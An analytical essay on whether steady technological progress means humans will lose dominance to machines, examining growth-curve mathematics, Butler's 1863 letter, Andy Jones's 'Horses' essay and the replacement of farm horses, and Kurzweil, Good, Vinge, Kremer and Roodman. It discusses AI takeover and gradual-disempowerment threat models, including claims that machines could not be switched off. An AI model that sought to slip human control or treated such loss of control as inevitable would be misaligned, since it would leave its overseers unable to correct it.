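# Does steady technological progress mean that humans will lose dominance over the world?

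## What the claim says and what it assumes

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 newspaper letter that machines would one day displace humans as the dominant power on Earth. The idea has come back many times since, mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The simplest version of the argument is that technology improves every year while people stay roughly as able as their grandparents were, so machines must eventually catch up, however far behind they are now, and will then run the world.

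This argument is more modest than the theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, each round faster than the last, because it requires neither that feedback nor any acceleration. In his June 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris based the argument on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. He argued that the speed of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

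The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recommends writing speculative arguments out as premises, since one can then see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what the denial costs. For the argument from steady progress there are five:

1. Technology improves steadily.
2. It will go on improving steadily.
3. Human ability stays fixed, or improves more slowly.
4. The machines' level of ability therefore passes the human level at some date.
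5. Once machines pass humans, humans lose dominance, meaning the final say over what happens in the world.

Only the first premise can be checked directly against past measurements. If a program's chess rating has risen by similar amounts for thirty years, the graph of those ratings is the evidence, and the main thing left to dispute is the choice of measure.

That the improvement will continue is a forecast, and here a trend gives partial support. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the companion website to a book about AI risk, a line that has stayed straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. The argument may need decades. Harris thinks that only a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war could stop progress for good, because intelligence is so valuable that people will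 keep improving their machines if they can. Chalmers, who defends a related argument for superintelligence, allows for more. He qualifies each of his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters: people might not want the machines, or governments might forbid them. He thought that obstacles of motive were the likeliest. His list is the more complete one, and a graph of past progress contains no information about a future ban. Much of the literature passes over this point. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of scenarios in which humans lose influence little by little, points out that such accounts share *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026)

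's point of attack, the assumption that technological progress goes on without interruption.

A graph of technological progress does not measure human ability, so the premise about human ability needs separate evidence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that IQ rose over the past century, though only slowly (the Flynn effect). He also quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. Drugs, genetic changes or brain implants might change that. Chalmers stipulates that the human baseline stays at current standards and that people with implants in their cognitive systems count as artificial. This simplifies the comparison, but it is not obvious that humans would have lost dominance if people with implants ran the world.

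If machines keep improving, the conclusion that they will pass humans is almost a matter of arithmetic, but it assumes that both belong on one scale and that somebody has marked the human level on it. A trend shows where machines are heading, not where the human level is. The If Anyone Builds It page gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can extend the trend in perplexity, but nobody can say in advance which value goes with which strength at chess. Walsh asks whether the human level means average intelligence or that of the smartest person who ever lived. Conscious Entities' *It’s not Intelligence*, a reply to Harris, asks the more basic question of what machines would be better at. It separates computation, inventiveness and agency (having desires, plans and intentions of one's own), and argues that rapid gains in computation are no reason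 to expect machines to overtake humans in the other two.

No trend in ability can establish the premise about dominance, because that premise concerns power. Even a perfect forecast of every test score for the next century would leave it open. Harris fills the gap with an analogy. People do not hate ants, but they destroy them without a qualm when an anthill stands where a building should go, and far more competent machines might treat people the same way. The analogy describes how a dominant party could behave but does not explain how machines would become dominant.

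### What "growing faster at a linear rate" can mean

People who make the argument sometimes say that technology is "growing faster at a linear rate". The phrase is ambiguous because it does not specify whether the level of technology, the yearly gain or the yearly percentage gain rises in a straight line. Five readings are possible, where A is the level of technology after t years and A₀ is the level at the start.

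- **Equal yearly increments.** The level rises by the same amount b every year: A = A₀ + bt. This is linear growth in the strict sense. The percentage rate falls as the level rises.
- **Increments that rise by a fixed amount.** The yearly gain starts at b and itself grows by c each year: A = A₀ + bt + ½ct². Mathematicians call this quadratic growth.
- **A constant percentage.** The level rises by the same proportion g every year: A = A₀e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth.
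- **A percentage that rises by a fixed amount.** The rate starts at g and grows by h each year: A = A₀e^(gt + ½ht²).
- **A percentage that rises with the level.** The rate starts at g and doubles whenever the level doubles: A = A₀/(1 − gt). This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity when t = 1/g.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, explains exponential growth with a bank account. At 1 percent interest, the bank adds 1 percent of the current balance each year, so a balance of any size doubles in about 70 years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as saying that people intuitively expect change to continue at its recent pace, but that the history of technology is exponential.

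In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that one equation can produce several of these shapes. In it, the speed of improvement equals kAʳ, where A is the present level of technology. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r expresses how much the present level helps with the next improvement. If r is 0, it doesn't help at all and growth is linear. Growth is quadratic at r = ½, exponential at r = 1, and hyperbolic at any r above 1.

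Growth at a percentage rate that rises with time falls outside this family, though it is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continues, the level follows e^(0.05t²), which eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. A rising growth rate alone therefore doesn't show that a curve will reach infinity at a finite date.

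### A worked example

Suppose a technology stands at 100 and human level is 200. In every version below, the technology at first improves by about 2 points, or 2 percent, a year.

| Shape of growth | Level after 10 years | Level after 25 years | Passes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2 points a year | 120 | 150 | year 50 |
| Quadratic: 2 points, rising by 0.1 a year | 125 | 181 | about year 29 |
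| Exponential: 2 percent a year | 122 | 165 | about year 35 |
| Rising percentage: 2 percent, plus 0.1 point a year | 128 | 225 | about year 22 |
| Hyperbolic: 2 percent at first, rising with the level | 125 | 200 | year 25 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 180 | 119 | 143 | never |

In the hyperbolic case, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. If the intervals keep halving forever, they add up to 50 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 50. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this; some limit that the formula leaves out would constrain the growth first.

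The S-curve comes from a small change to the exponential equation. Ord gives the growth rate as kA − kA²/K, where A is the level of technology and K is its ceiling. The subtracted term is small while A is far below K, and it cancels the growth at K. With a ceiling of 180, the technology in the example stands at 166 after 50 years and 178 after 100, and it keeps improving without ever reaching 200.

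After ten years, all six versions lie between 119 and 128. With ordinary measurement error, an observer would struggle to tell them apart, although one passes human level twelve years later and another never does. Knowing the names of the shapes isn't enough to predict the order of arrival either. The quadratic curve reaches 200 before the exponential one, which doesn't overtake it until around year 114.

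The shape also determines how long machines spend within the human range. Suppose the average person is at 200 and the best is at 240. Machines would take another 20 years to get from one to the other with linear growth, about nine with exponential growth, and about four with hyperbolic growth.

Changing the scale, by contrast, does not change the year in which the lines meet. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes linear if one plots the logarithm of the level. The human level is then plotted on the same logarithmic scale, so the lines still cross at the same date.

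So the shape of the progress curve determines when machines surpass human ability. They would fail to surpass it only if their ability has a limit below human level, progress stops before they reach that level, or humans improve fast enough to keep up.

Harris's remark that any progress is enough is therefore too strong. Walsh describes a system in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the technology in the example gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it approaches 200 but never passes it. But Ord points out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as they do in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. A technology that gained 50, 25, 16.7 and 12.5 points would stand at 204 after the fourth step. The argument requires that the gains eventually add up to enough to close the gap.

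Human improvement can delay the crossing or prevent it. If the human level rises by 1 point a year while the technology gains 2, the crossing moves from year 50 to year 100, and if both gain 2 it never comes. It also never comes if the human level grows by half a percent a year. That is 1 point a year at the start, half the technology's pace, but it compounds. The technology, still gaining 2 points a year, gets to within about 23 points around year 139 and then falls behind for good. The claim therefore has to assume that humans will improve more slowly than the technology over the whole period, not only that they do today.

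### Three things that "losing dominance" can mean

The argument moves from a worked example about performance on a scale to a conclusion about who rules. The phrase "losing dominance" tends to conflate three different situations between the two.

In the mildest sense of losing dominance, machines outperform humans at a task, or at most tasks. When a graph shows machine performance rising above human performance, it establishes only this sense, and only for whatever the graph measures. Chalmers makes a related point that people care about intelligence because of particular capacities, including the capacity to take over the world, and that how closely any of these correlates with a measured ability is a separate question.

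A second possibility is that the economy no longer needs human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a path on which the share of income that goes to human labour falls towards zero while people stay well off through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. Harris imagines a similar best case, in which a perfectly safe machine ends drudgery and most intellectual work. He worries about inequality and war in such a world, even though the machine behaves exactly as its makers intended.

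Losing dominance in the full sense means that humans no longer decide what happens. The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also reaches this point, because AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of economic decisions until people can no longer direct the economy towards goals they have chosen. Neither wealth nor legal title prevents this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but have lost their effective influence.

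Handing over decisions does not by itself mean losing dominance. People often delegate to doctors, pilots and civil servants who know more than they do, while keeping the power to change the goals or dismiss the delegate. *It’s not Intelligence* argues that if systems without agency can compute and invent, people can use those systems as readily as any rebellious machine could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

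## The view that steady progress is enough

Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) that steady progress, without any acceleration, is enough to end human dominance, though he gave no measurements. Andy Jones made the same case in *Horses* (December 2025), using figures for steam engines, chess programs and his own job at an AI company. They differ about what happens to people afterwards, because Butler expected machines to keep needing them.

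### Butler's letter

Butler was running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he wrote the letter, which *The Press* of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. He had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and in the letter he treats machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. To show how far machines have improved, he compares the oldest ones, such as the lever and the pulley, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He writes that animals and plants advance slowly compared with these "gigantic strides", but he does not claim that machines are improving at an increasing rate.

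Butler also hints at why machines would keep improving. He thinks usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, so ordinary self-interest is enough to drive the trend.

He believes that people are already losing control. Every day more of them are "bound down as slaves" to tend the machines, and more devote their working lives to improving them. He therefore thinks it is "simply a question of time" before machines hold the real supremacy over the world. He expects people to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, not to be exterminated. He thinks they will probably be better off than they are now, because the machines will depend on them for fuel, repairs and building new machines. This could change if machines learned to reproduce without help, but he thinks that day is very remote.

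His remedy is "war to the death". He says people should destroy every machine and go back to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers that the objection proves their servitude has already begun.

Butler's letter gives no figures for the power of engines or the number of workers who tend machines, and no date for when machines would take over. The one trend he offers as a sign of lost control is the growing number of people who look after machines. This does not show who is in charge, since grooms feed horses and nurse them when they are sick without being ruled by them. His remark about the remedy contains a better test, which is whether people could still do without machines if they wanted to. But even that measures dependence more than rule, because people could not give up wheat either, and wheat does not rule them.

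It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant any of this. In 1872 he expanded the idea into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon*, and some critics took the chapters for mockery of Darwin. Butler wrote to Darwin to explain himself (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. In another letter he assured Darwin that his new preface made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines". He had a motive for playing the idea down, since he admired Darwin and feared that he had offended him. He had also put a good deal of work into it, rewriting and enlarging his original letter about machines twice, according to his preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*. *Babbage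 Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the early history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

Butler's letter may contain a good argument even if he meant it as a joke, so his intentions matter less than the opposite view, which he worked out two years later. In "Lucubratio Ebria", an article from July 1865 reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he describes tools as extra limbs and a human being as a "vertebrate machinate mammal". On this view, the premise that human ability stays fixed is false. A better plough or printing press makes its users more capable, so people improve along with their technology and there is no separate competitor for them to fall behind. In the *Erewhon* preface, Butler says this second view led him to a theory he believed to be "quite sound", but he makes no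 such claim there for the first.

The two views differ on machines that can work without a user. A plough acts as a limb only while somebody is holding it. Butler's forecast that machines will treat people kindly has a similar limit, because it assumes that machines will always need attendants. George Eliot dropped that assumption in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, her narrator expects machines to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and to put first the less skilled and then the most skilled people out of work. Butler had offered the life of a horse as a comfort, but he was writing in 1863, when the number of horses was still rising.

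### Jones's essay

Jones describes himself as an engineer-researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He first gave *Horses* as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025, and he says the opinions are his own, not his employer's.

In the essay, Jones describes the same pattern in engines, chess and AI. He writes that steam engines were invented in 1700 and then got 20 percent better every decade for 200 years. For the first 120 of those years, horses "didn't notice at all". Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. He concludes that progress in engines was steady but "equivalence to horses was sudden". He says computer chess followed the same course over 40 years.

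He first points out that the world was spending the equivalent of 2 percent of US GDP a year on AI data centres, and that the amount had been doubling steadily for a few years. His second example is his own job. In 2024 a large part of it was answering technical questions from new staff, and he and other long-serving colleagues handled about 4,000 a month. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 percent of the questions that used to come to him had gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that it costs a thousandth of what he does. He expects people to have much less time than the two decades horses had.

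These figures come from one workplace, which also builds the model, and Jones does not report how often its answers were right. The figures also combine a shift of existing questions from people to Claude with a large increase in the number of questions answered. If 80 percent of the 4,000 questions moved to Claude, they account for about 3,200 of its 30,000 answers, and nearly nine in ten answers went to questions that Jones and his colleagues had not been handling before. The company may have hired more people, and staff probably ask more when asking takes little effort and interrupts nobody. Jones also says that answering questions was only part of his job. His losing that task very quickly is evidence for machines overtaking people in the mildest of the senses set out earlier.

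### Checking the engines and the horses

An improvement of 20 percent a decade is exponential growth. An engine improving at that rate doubles in quality about every 38 years, and after 200 years it is about 38 times as good as the first one. Linear growth at the pace of the first decade would have made it only five times as good. In Jones's three examples, engines improve by a constant percentage and spending doubles at regular intervals, but chess programs gain a fixed number of rating points each year. By "steady" he seems to mean only that each trend keeps to its own pattern.

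His dates also need correcting. A hundred and twenty years from 1700 is 1820, but the collapse he describes begins in 1930. The essay skips the century in between, when the number of horses grew for most of the time. US farms had about 7 million horses in 1870, 15 million in 1890 and nearly 20 million in 1910. In England, the number of working horses did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million, even though railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery.

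Part of the reason is that horses complemented trains, so more trains meant more demand for horses. Until the motor lorry, goods travelled to and from the station by horse and wagon. We can't tell from the counts how much of the increase this explains. The American population was also growing, and about six in seven American horses in 1900 were on farms, where they mostly pulled ploughs and other implements. Railways raised demand for farm horses too, since distant land is worth ploughing only if the crop can reach a market. So engines did affect horses long before 1930, and for much of that time they made horses more useful. This makes the precedent more worrying than in Jones's version, because demand for horses rose before it fell, and rising demand for people who work with AI might not rule out a later fall either.

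Census tables from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) put the peak number of horses and mules at more than 25 million, in 1920. Jones's figure of 25 million horses for that year is therefore right if it includes mules, but the decline took longer than he says.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Share of the 1920 number |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | more than 25 million | 100 percent |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | about 75 percent |
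| 1939 | 15.2 million | about 60 percent |
| 1945 | 11.6 million | about 45 percent |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | about 30 percent |
| 1954 | 4.1 million | about 16 percent |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | about 12 percent |

The number of horses on farms fell by 60 percent from 1930 to 1950, using USDA's count for 1950. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by nearly 90 percent, about twice as long as Jones says. Farm counts leave out horses in towns, but their number fell earlier, from about 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920, so including them would only make the decline start sooner.

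No single decade of the decline in farm horses and mules looks like a collapse. Farms lost about 6 million of these animals in the 1920s, between 4 and 5 million in the 1930s and about 7 million in the 1940s. The decline also began at different times in different places. *Show Less Horses*, a newspaper item of 1944, reported that the number of farm horses had fallen every year since 1915, but that the number of mules, which worked mainly in the South, did not peak until 1925.

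Tractors replaced them. Southeast AgNet (2026), an American farming news outlet, cites census figures of about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules. So the number of tractors grew by about 9 percent a year, while engines, at Jones's rate, improved by less than 2 percent a year. His single curve also joins two different inventions, the steam engine of 1700 and the internal combustion engine used in tractors. The spread of the machines sped up, which could happen even if they weren't improving any faster.

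### Why a smooth change can bring a sudden replacement

Jones's main point survives these corrections, because buyers choose the cheaper option, however fast the gap is closing. Suppose ploughing an acre always costs $10 with horses and at first costs $30 with an engine. The engine does 20 percent more work for the same money every decade, so the cost per acre falls to $25 after ten years and to about $21 after twenty. A farmer who cares only about price keeps using horses until just after year 60, when the engine's cost drops below $10. The farmer then has no reason to keep horses, even though the engine has improved at the same rate throughout.

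Horses cost more on some farms than on others. Suppose they cost $12 an acre on one third of the land, $10 on another third and $8 on the rest.

| Year | Engine's cost per acre | Share of the work done by horses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | all |
| 25 | $19.00 | all |
| 50 | $12.10 | all |
| 55 | $11.00 | two thirds |
| 65 | $9.20 | one third |
| 75 | $7.60 | none |

The horses keep all the work for fifty years and then lose it within about 22 years. Progress doesn't have to be exponential for this to happen. If the engine's cost instead fell by a third of a dollar every year, it would still reach $10 in year 60.

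Lower prices would not have kept horses in work for long. An owner can hire out a team more cheaply, but not for less than the cost of its feed and stabling. If the price of ploughing with a horse can fall from $10 to $8 an acre, the engine takes about twelve years longer to match it. People also need a minimum income, set by the price of food and housing. Their wages may stay above that minimum through comparative advantage, the gain from specialising in whatever one is relatively least bad at.

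Other factors make real replacements more gradual than the single-farm example. A farmer who owns a healthy team compares the full price of a tractor with the cost of feeding the horses for another year, and may wait until they are old. Southeast AgNet points out that farmers also had to learn how to run, maintain and repair the machines. So the change could be abrupt on each farm while the national total of horses declined over forty years.

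The task that Jones lost is closer to the abrupt case. One employer introduced software that all staff could use immediately, without first waiting for old equipment to wear out, as a farmer might wait for a team of horses to age. This is a fair reason to expect AI to replace some kinds of work faster than tractors replaced horses, at least where a cheap answer is good enough.

The example also makes "equivalence" less demanding than it sounds. A tractor cannot eat grass or produce foals, but it only had to plough more cheaply than a horse to replace it. Similarly, machines could take over a great deal of human work before anyone would say that they had reached human level. Predicting this would require comparing what each task costs when done by a machine and by a person, because the number of people employed at the task would show little sign of the change until shortly before it happened.

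### Whether horses are a fair comparison

The main objection to the comparison is that horses owned nothing, had no vote and did not choose to build engines. Farmers bought tractors because they expected to profit from them, and they or their customers received the gains. Owners also chose to shrink the herd by no longer breeding animals they didn't need. People decide for themselves whether to have children. Before the break-even point arrives, they can also strike, tax the owners of machines or vote for laws that limit what machines may do.

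The comparison is also weak as an argument about dominance, because horses never had any to lose. People had the final say on American farms in 1920, and they still had it in 1959, when tractors had replaced nearly all the horses. The replacement of horses is a precedent for the second sense of losing dominance, in which the economy stops needing a group's work, but not for the third, in which a ruling group loses its power to decide.

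A defender of the argument can reply that people could own the machines and still lose influence over what happens. Butler anticipated this reply. He thought that machines might one day reproduce by themselves because "man's interest lies in that direction", so that people would bring about their own subjection by pursuing their own interests. In *Erewhon* he is more careful, writing only that man "at present believes" this to be in his interest (quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*).

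A farmer who owned a tractor in 1950 was free to sell it and go back to horses, but that freedom was of little use because his neighbours would then have undersold him. If a machine also chose his crops, negotiated their sale and managed his loans, all so skilfully that he could not check its decisions, he would still have the legal right to overrule it. But he could no longer tell when he should, and he would risk losing money each time he did. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar path for whole societies. People who own no machines have even less to rely on. If they live on wages, machines could replace them as tractors replaced horses, although people can still vote.

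The reply shows that ownership and influence can separate, but not that steady progress will separate them. The farmer with the tractor could no longer farm with horses, but he still decided what to grow. Competition also constrains a single owner more than it constrains a government, which can impose the same rule on all the competitors within its borders. Butler treats the impossibility of destroying every machine as proof of servitude, but people may be unable to live without machines in general and still be able to switch off any particular one.

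## The view that technology speeds up its own progress

Butler and Jones assume that machines improve at a steady pace. Other writers think this assumption makes future advances seem further off than they are, because people use existing technology to invent new technology. For example, engineers design new computers on old ones, and better farming feeds more inventors. If this feedback is strong enough, the growth rate itself rises, and machines will surpass humans sooner than people would predict from the recent pace.

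Ray Kurzweil thinks the feedback has been at work since life began, while I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge expect it to start once machines are more intelligent than people. If Good and Vinge are right, the feedback cannot explain how machines surpass people in the first place.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential" one. People who hold the linear view expect the next century to bring a hundred years of change at today's pace. Kurzweil thinks this is a natural mistake, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. The public ignored the internet when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers over two years in the 1980s, but noticed a decade later when it grew at the same percentage rate from 20 million to 80 million.

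He also cites the project to read the human genome. When it began, critics calculated that the work would take thousands of years at the speed laboratories then had, but the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. If the speed of such a project doubles every year, it has done less than half a percent of the work after seven of the fifteen years, and it does more than half in the last year. A linear forecast made at the midpoint would therefore put the finish far too late.

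Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first hundred of those would take 25 years. Both figures treat each decade as if it ran throughout at the rate reached at its end. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the century brings about 15,000 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30. That correction does little harm to his case, but a more serious problem is that nobody can measure a "year of progress". He infers the pace from the gaps between milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. People remember recent milestones in finer detail, which would make the gaps shrink even if the pace were constant.

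Kurzweil has better data for computing. He plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

He knows that no single method of building computers can improve forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and he expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips, the trend known as Moore's law, to end by 2019. But flat chips were the fifth method in his series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one method neared its limit, engineers moved to another, and together the S-curves formed an exponential.

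A series of S-curves can also combine into other shapes. If every new method multiplies performance by a thousand and lasts twenty years, the overall trend is exponential, with some bumps. If every new method adds the same fixed amount over the same period, the trend is linear. If no new method turns up, progress levels off at the top of the last S-curve. Kurzweil expects more methods because each stage supplies better tools for finding the next, such as software for designing chips. His record of five methods supports this for computing, but it is little evidence about technologies that have had only one.

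Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of the feedback. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of the computers. The result is ordinary exponential growth, at a constant percentage per year. To make the percentage rise, he adds the assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially. (The formula he prints as the solution describes a percentage that rises by a fixed amount each year, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, in which the percentage itself grows exponentially.) The acceleration in his model therefore comes from growing spending, which can grow faster than the economy for decades, as it did with computers, but not forever.

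### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

The estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Kurzweil replies that this would move his dates by only a few years, and he is right if the growth continues. At the rate his formula gives for the early 2020s, computers become ten times as powerful for the same money in about three years. With linear growth, if the human level were ten times higher than estimated, the wait would be roughly ten times as long. Exponential growth therefore helps the argument about humans and machines, because the argument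 then needs only a rough estimate of the human level.

But the calculation covers only hardware, which Kurzweil called "necessary but not sufficient" for human ability. For the software, he proposed scanning a human brain in detail and copying its design, and he expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan it from inside. The resolution of brain scanners had improved steadily, but he had no comparable trend for how well people understand the scans, which they would need to do to turn one into a working mind. His forecast for intelligence therefore has much weaker support than his forecast for computing power.

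Ray Kurzweil thinks that a machine that reaches human-level intelligence will "necessarily soar past it". A computer can copy what it has learned to millions of others, while a person who learns French cannot pass on the knowledge that way. Computers also calculate faster than neurons and remember exactly.

He says that progress will get out of our control and that it is an illusion to believe people could switch the machines off. But he does not conclude that humans will lose dominance. He expects people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation remains human, and he thinks superhuman intelligences will look like "transcendent servants" to anyone who stays unenhanced. Chalmers counts people with implants in their cognitive systems as artificial, so he would describe the same future as one in which machines had overtaken humans.

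### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would set off what Good calls an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never have to invent anything else, as long as the first such machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

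Good also answers an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agrees that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thinks it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price, though he gives no calculation for this. He puts the value of such a machine at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

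The weak point in Good's argument is the word "better", which doesn't specify how much a machine improves on its own design or how long that takes. If each machine is twice as good a designer as its predecessor but the next improvement is four times as hard to find, each generation takes twice as long as the last. Good shows that machines could take over the work of invention, but whether invention then accelerates depends on how fast the problems get harder.

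In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He bases this forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware. Superhuman intelligence might come from AI, but also from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He expects progress to become much faster afterwards, and compares the change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action without taking it. Vinge argues that a mind that ran such simulations at far higher speed would outpace people in the same way.

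Vinge also describes how runaway progress might fail to happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers thought, in which case the computers of 1992 were as much as ten billion times too weak to match a human brain. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines without runaway progress.

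In Vinge's account, the steady trend brings machines to the human level and the acceleration comes afterwards. Good's explosion also starts from a machine that already exceeds people. Both accounts therefore give a reason to think that machines would not stay near the human level for long, but no reason to think that they will overtake people sooner than a steady trend suggests. Machines would overtake people sooner only if they sped up research while people were still better at much of it.

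### Population as a precedent

This kind of feedback may have operated for most of human history, with people rather than machines doing the inventing. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that inventing something takes the same amount of work however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of making a useful invention, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. For most of history, better technology also meant more food, and more food meant more people. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is hyperbolic growth.

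The estimates he uses fit this roughly until the 1960s.

| Year | World population | Yearly growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045 percent |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056 percent |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25 percent |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58 percent |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0 percent |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8 percent |

The early figures are very uncertain, but growth rates must have been tiny, since anything faster would have produced far more people by the year 1. But a rising growth rate does not by itself prove that population caused the rise, because technology might have sped up for some other reason.

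Kremer therefore looks for cases where the two explanations make different predictions. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120. The test is only suggestive, because five regions are a small sample and they also differed in climate and in native crops and animals.

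The economist Charles Jones objected to the assumption that technology grows at a rate proportional to population. If it did, growth should have sped up after 1945 as population rose, and it did not. Jones proposed that improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Kremer shows that the historical feedback between population and technology still accelerates growth under this change. If each inventor adds only a fixed amount to the level of technology, whatever that level is, a constant number of inventors would produce linear growth. But in Kremer's model, with land earning about a third of output, doubling technology eventually supports about eight times as many people, and the extra inventors more than make up for the extra difficulty.

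The feedback weakened when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks this explains why world output has grown faster and faster over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at about the same rate for the last 150. Growth accelerated while more output led to more people, then settled down when that stopped. AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since a company could pay for more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher without waiting for anyone to be born and educated.

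### Roodman's projection

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman examines how seriously to take the long acceleration. He estimates that the value of the world's annual output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He then fits a model in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, and random shocks such as plagues and wars can disrupt that growth for a long time.

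The fitted model made infinite output all but certain, though he had hoped that the randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date for infinite output of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Starting from 10,000 BC, the same model gives a median date of 1527.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and he calls the result an "impossible future". When he fitted the model to the data before a given date and used it to predict the next figure, growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower than predicted since 1990. The range of 16 years also assumes that the model has the right form, so it leaves out the largest source of doubt. In a similar calculation from 1960, population became infinite in 2026. In the abstract of his technical paper,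 Roodman adds that the infinities disappear once a model lets the economy use up natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. He takes the fit as evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long term and that its possible futures vary widely.

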